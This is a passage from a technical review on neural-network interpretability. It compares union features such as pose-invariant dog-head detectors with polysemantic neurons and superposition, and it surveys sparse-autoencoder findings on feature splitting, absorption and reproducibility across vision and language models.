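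It isn't clear that the middle step is necessary either. Earlier models went straight from specific views to full view invariance. In the published peer review of the AlexNet study, a reviewer pointed out that the researchers had not tested whether a network could still become view-invariant if it were prevented from learning mirror-symmetric tuning. Farzmahdi and colleagues also agreed that VGGFace, a network trained specifically to identify faces, does not show the kind of tuning seen in AL.

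A more basic objection is that the symmetry may partly come from the images. The two profiles of a head have similar outlines and similar amounts of light and dark, so a neuron sensitive to such properties would respond similarly to both without recognizing a face. Farzmahdi and colleagues tried to prevent this by equalizing brightness and contrast across their images. Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini report in a 2025 conference poster, *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, that confounds of this kind remain. They add that equalizing the images' spectra, the amounts of coarse and fine detail, doesn't solve the problem. Primates devote more cortex to the center of the visual field, and trained networks also rely more on features near the center, so two images that match overall can still differ in the region that affects responses more.

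This objection is more serious for the monkeys than for the networks. The two networks trained on mirrored digits had the same training images and the same test, yet only one developed strong mirror-symmetric tuning. Image properties might raise both networks' scores, but they don't easily explain the difference. The macaque recordings have no comparable control.

### Vision transformers and language models

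Mirror-symmetric tuning peaked at the fully connected or pooling layers in every convolutional network that Farzmahdi and colleagues examined, including ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt. The vision transformer they tested didn't show this pattern. This is evidence against a universal pooling mechanism, but a transformer could still contain unions in layers where their index of mirror-symmetric tuning doesn't detect them.

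So far, the closest match between a transformer and InceptionV1 involves curves. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. They labelled about 6,600 features across three vision transformers. In one transformer, they found curve detectors that together cover all angles, and they traced the circuit behind a detector for arcs that bulge upwards. Color-contrast features feed a line detector, line features feed a simple curve detector, and curve and line features together feed the upward-arc detector. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order, despite its very different architecture.

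The connections match as well as the features, which is better evidence for universality than matching features alone. Still, the curve circuit assembles an arc from pieces, so it is closer to an AND than to a union. The other examples also combine parts or properties. A feature for Granny Smith apples draws on green color and round shape, and one for freight cars draws on wheels, containers and graffiti.

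Their method would also tend to miss a union. It scores each connection on a particular image by multiplying how strongly the earlier feature affects the later one by how far the earlier feature's activity is from its median across the dataset. A right-facing detector would be inactive on a photograph of a left-facing dog. Its median would also be zero, because it is inactive on most photographs, so its connection to the joint detector would score zero. The resulting circuit would contain the left-facing detector and the joint detector, and look like a simple chain. A researcher would have to trace the joint detector on photographs of dogs facing each way and compare the two circuits to reveal the union.

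The nearest analogue in a language model involves refusing requests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku forms a general "harmful requests" feature during finetuning, the later stage of training that shapes its behavior as an assistant. This feature combines features for specific kinds of harmful request, which the model learned in pretraining, when it learned to predict text. In their summary, they describe the general feature as "aggregated from" the specific ones and do not call it a union.

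The difference in wording may matter. Suppose three specific features each have an activity of 0.3, and the general feature fires when its total input exceeds 0.5. The sum is 0.9, so the general feature fires. A strict OR would stay off, because none of the three is enough alone. Adding up weak signs of harm could help a model decide whether to refuse, but it makes the general feature less like a union.

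A dog's head can't face left and right at once, so the detectors for the two directions can inhibit each other with little downside. But a single request can easily be harmful in two ways, and inhibition between the detectors for those harms would then weaken the response when it should be strong. The symmetry arguments for images also don't apply, because no transformation like mirroring turns one kind of harmful request into another. Researchers could still test for a union by suppressing one specific feature and checking which requests the general feature responds to.

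## How a union differs from a polysemantic neuron

A union of left-facing and right-facing dog heads can use the same arithmetic as a polysemantic neuron for dog heads and cars. Both have two positive incoming weights and a low threshold, so we can't tell them apart from these numbers alone.

The same ambiguity arises in networks that compute only logic. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on Boolean formulas, including plain ORs. Each feature used several neurons, and the sets of neurons overlapped, so the neurons were polysemantic. A neuron could therefore have positive weights from two inputs because the formula joins them with an OR, or because two unrelated features share the neuron.

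Olah and colleagues call any feature that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", and in their glossary the term covers both the pose-invariant dog head detector and polysemantic neurons. A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated *latent variables*, which are underlying properties of the scene, such as whether it contains a car. A "pure" feature responds to only one. The dog head detector is arguably pure, since both of its cases are versions of one latent variable, the presence of a dog's head.

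The main example of a polysemantic neuron in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that researchers optimized to activate it contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle visual feature common to all three. Two of the three cases are parts of the same animal, so the neuron is partly like a union, but the car fronts make it clearly polysemantic.

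### A car detector spread over dog detectors

A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and car windows in the upper part. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than having another dedicated car detector. They called this *superposition*.

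The network isolates cars before it mixes them with dogs in the mixed4c neuron. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the mixing, that detecting cars and detecting dogs are too intertwined for the network to separate easily. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves neurons. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

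A toy example shows how this can work. Let a and b be two dog features and c a car feature, each either 0 or 1. Two neurons store all three:

n₁ = a + c

n₂ = b + c

Three units in a later layer then recover them:

a′ = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)

b′ = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

c′ = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

| Present in the image | n₁ | n₂ | a′ | b′ | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog feature a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog feature b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
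| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dog features | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we look only at n₁, it could be a union of a and c. The last row shows a drawback of sharing neurons, which is that two dog features together produce the same activities as a car. Superposition therefore works best when few of the features that share neurons are present at once. Olah and colleagues likewise expect the network to recover its dog features accurately as long as cars and dogs don't occur together.

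Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. For example, a positive weight from a neuron for dogs and cars to a neuron for wheels and fur might be there because cars have wheels. The same weight also links dogs to wheels, a side effect that other weights have to cancel. A union doesn't cause this problem, because one explanation covers all its cases. For example, a dog's head is evidence of a dog whichever way it faces.

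### Possible criteria

Whether the cases occur together is a poor way to tell a union from a polysemantic neuron. The cases can be nearly exclusive in both, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot and one head can't face both ways. They can also overlap in both. The polysemantic neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces and cat legs, which often appear in the same photograph, and the cases behind the general "harmful requests" feature can overlap too.

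A better criterion is what later units do with the result. A neuron has the same outgoing weights whichever case activated it, so later units can separate the cases only by comparing it with other neurons, as a′ does by subtracting n₂. Adler and colleagues make this separation part of their proposed framework for deeper networks. They write each layer's weight matrix as

W = CD

where D decodes the shared neurons of the previous layer into one value per feature, and C spreads those values over shared neurons again.

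Researchers could test for this difference by setting the unit to zero. In the toy example, setting n₁ to zero turns off a′ when dog feature a is present and c′ when a car is present. Setting the pose-invariant dog head detector to zero should instead weaken the same later units whether the head faces left or right.

But some polysemantic neurons would pass as unions on this test. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes attempts to prevent superposition by training language models with very few active neurons, in the extreme case only one at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons could still be polysemantic. The paper explains this with a hypothetical network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next word.

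If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word with certainty and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors joining A and B even if they have nothing in common. No later unit can separate them, because there is no second neuron to compare with.

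| | Pose-invariant dog head | Dog neuron that also carries cars | Neuron that joins A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the cases occur together at one spot? | No | Rarely | Never |
| Do later units separate them? | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Does one underlying variable cover them? | Yes | No | No |

The remaining criterion, a single underlying variable, gives the expected answer in all three columns, but it is also the vaguest. Mathematically, "cat or car" could be defined as one variable too. When the cases are transformed versions of each other, a more objective criterion is that the unit should respond to every version the transformation produces. A unit that responds to both left-facing and right-facing heads meets this criterion, because mirroring a head twice returns the original, so there are only two versions. No rotation or mirroring turns a dog into a car, but none turns a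 long-snouted dog into a short-snouted one either, and most people would call those two cases related.

### Taking the cases apart

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested whether the cases of a polysemantic unit share a hidden property. They chose a unit in AlexNet that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. For each kind of image, they estimated how much each grid of weights in the earlier layers contributed to the unit's response, then removed the least important grids without retraining the network.

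As the researchers removed more weights, the terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders before its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit lost them in the opposite order. If terriers and cylinders activated the unit through a shared property, a circuit that preserved one response would also preserve the other. The two circuits used much the same weights in the first layer and diverged after that. When the researchers split the images at random into two mixed halves as a control, the resulting circuits were not separable.

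This is good evidence against a shared property, but it doesn't distinguish polysemantic neurons from other units with several inputs. In the same study, a detector for concentric circles also split into mostly separate circuits, and those for arcs at two rotations shared less than a tenth of their weights. Pruning should also split a union of left-facing and right-facing heads, but not a detector for a loose jumble of head parts. It would therefore be more useful for checking that the dog head circuit has two separate pathways than for showing that its cases are related.

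Sparse autoencoders take apart a whole layer at once. They approximate the layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its direction (a weighted combination of neurons), and b is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in the approximation and active features. The dictionary can contain more features than the layer has neurons, so it can separate features that share neurons.

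In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers and found curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covers. The method also split a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. In these, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew.

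Rotating one of the neuron's two curves produces the other, so they are related cases. But the neuron isn't invariant to rotation, because it doesn't respond to curves at the many other orientations rotation produces.

A second method, introduced in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), measures such relations by giving each feature 32 directions, one for each version of the image under 16 rotations, with and without mirroring. Comparing a feature's directions shows which of these transformations it is invariant to. In layer mixed3b, a curve feature's directions match only after a full turn, while a line feature's match after half a turn. Comparing the sets of directions for different features shows which features are rotated or mirrored copies of each other, and the resulting groups largely match the families that researchers had grouped by hand. In mixed4c,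 where the dog head circuit ends, a mirror-invariant head feature should have matching directions for an image and its mirror image.

### Later work on InceptionV1

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) comes closest to replicating the dog head circuit. In layer mixed4b, Bozoukov found one feature for animals facing left and another for animals facing right. Both feed a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to be for dog legs.

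This is useful evidence because the method can find features spread over several neurons, and it still found the same pattern in the same part of the network. The later features differ in body part and fur, not in the direction the animal faces, as we would expect if later units treat the two cases alike. But this is one example, and Bozoukov doesn't measure how much each side contributes or what happens to the joint feature when one side is removed.

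Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question whether InceptionV1's curve detectors are separate features. They used a dictionary whose entries are blocks of several directions instead of single directions. One 16-direction block was active for curves at every orientation, whereas each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature covers only a narrow range. They call the large number of curve features in sparse autoencoders "an artifact of the featurizer".

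In the simplest version of such a block, a curve with strength r and orientation θ has the coordinates

z = (r cos θ, r sin θ)

The length of z is r at every orientation, so it is invariant to rotation, while the coordinates still contain the orientation. The same sum of squares makes the energy model of complex cells independent of phase. On this view, the curve detectors and a union over all of them are two ways of reading the same block. The real block also has components that repeat two and three times per turn.

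This result depends partly on Fel and colleagues' assumption that a layer's activity is a sum of points on low-dimensional shapes, just as ordinary sparse autoencoders assume a sum of single directions. In support of this, they found that blocks of two to four directions describe the activity of another vision model, DINOv3, in fewer bits than single directions do. They didn't examine dog heads, but left-facing and right-facing heads could also be two ends of a continuous range of angles, with front views in between. A neuron that responds equally to both ends would still be joining them.

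### Feature splitting

With sparse autoencoders, the size of the dictionary can determine whether a researcher finds the union or its cases. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small language model. The one with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features there were three, for letters, for digits and for base64 that encodes ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. They called this *feature splitting*. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as

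θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ

where θ is the broad feature and the θⱼ are specific features that barely overlap.

Feature splitting looks like a union over cases, but a union joins detectors from one layer in a later layer, while splitting is a difference between two dictionaries for the same layer. Suppose a small dictionary for mixed4c contains one dog head feature and a large one contains separate features for left-facing and right-facing heads. Both dictionaries can be accurate. The large one can separate the cases only if some activity in mixed4c still depends on direction, but that activity could come from neurons other than the invariant head detector. Finding separate features in a layer therefore doesn't refute the claim that one of its neurons computes a union.

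*HiPACE* (2026) derives a threshold for when a dictionary should use a general feature. Suppose that k related specific features are active at once, each adding some detail of size α, and that every active feature costs a penalty λ. Using all k features costs kλ. Using one general feature costs λ plus an error of kα² for the lost detail. The two costs are equal when

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

and above this value the general feature is cheaper. With two active features the threshold is 2α². With only one there is no threshold, because a single specific feature costs as much as the general one and loses nothing. A dog's head faces one way at a time, so a large enough dictionary should prefer separate features whenever the layer retains any trace of direction.

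A general feature can also fail to fire on some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call *absorption*. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire for "short". It derives both splitting and absorption from what is optimal for a sparse dictionary, so more training would not remove them. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cites mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. A dog head feature could fail to fire for a breed that has its own feature, even if the network's dog head neuron responds to that breed.

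Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return a set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, the cases would be the real features and the union a summary of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the language model GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, so small dictionaries are not just summaries.

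Larger dictionaries also combined features. Three colors and three shapes need only six features, but a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so each image activates one feature instead of two. A feature for left-facing dog heads could likewise be a combination of "dog head" and "facing left", and no more basic than either. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

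Others have changed the dictionary to keep both levels. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, because ordinary dictionaries can learn separate features for commas and question marks without learning one for punctuation. In the tree, a union would be a parent and its cases would be its children. But the tree describes the dictionary, so researchers would still have to check the weights to find out whether the network computes the parent from the children.

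Continuous features could make splitting much worse. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the autoencoders split the circle into dozens of ever narrower features. In a simulation with one such continuous feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million distinct features. They don't know whether this happens in real networks. When their toy features also varied in strength, the splitting stopped early.

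### Whether the features are reliable

Splitting also makes dictionaries harder to compare. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) calculate how similar a broad feature is to one of its cases. If the case accounts for a share s of the broad feature's total squared activity, and both are equally active whenever the case occurs, the similarity of their activations is √s. A union of two equally common cases therefore has a similarity of about 0.71 with each, and a union of ten has about 0.32. A search for one-to-one matches could easily miss the union, so Suvorikova and colleagues let one feature match several others in proportion to their shares. They also prove that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or have identical activations but directions at right angles.

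Even dictionaries of the same size differ. Bricken and colleagues compared two language models that differed only in their random seeds. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct a layer's activity and preserve the model's predictions. The other features each had little effect, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that did recur. This fits the idea that different dictionaries divide the same block in different places. Case detectors that recur across seeds would be better evidence of separate cases than ones that change with the seed.

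Matched features should also have the same effect on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this in the vision model DINOv2 and finds that the share of matched pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduces the basic extraction of interpretable features in the language model Llama 3.1, but finds that the effects of changing the features' activity are fragile and depend on the layer, the size of the change and the context. It also finds that features with similar themes are difficult to distinguish, which is a particular problem for unions because their cases are similar by definition.
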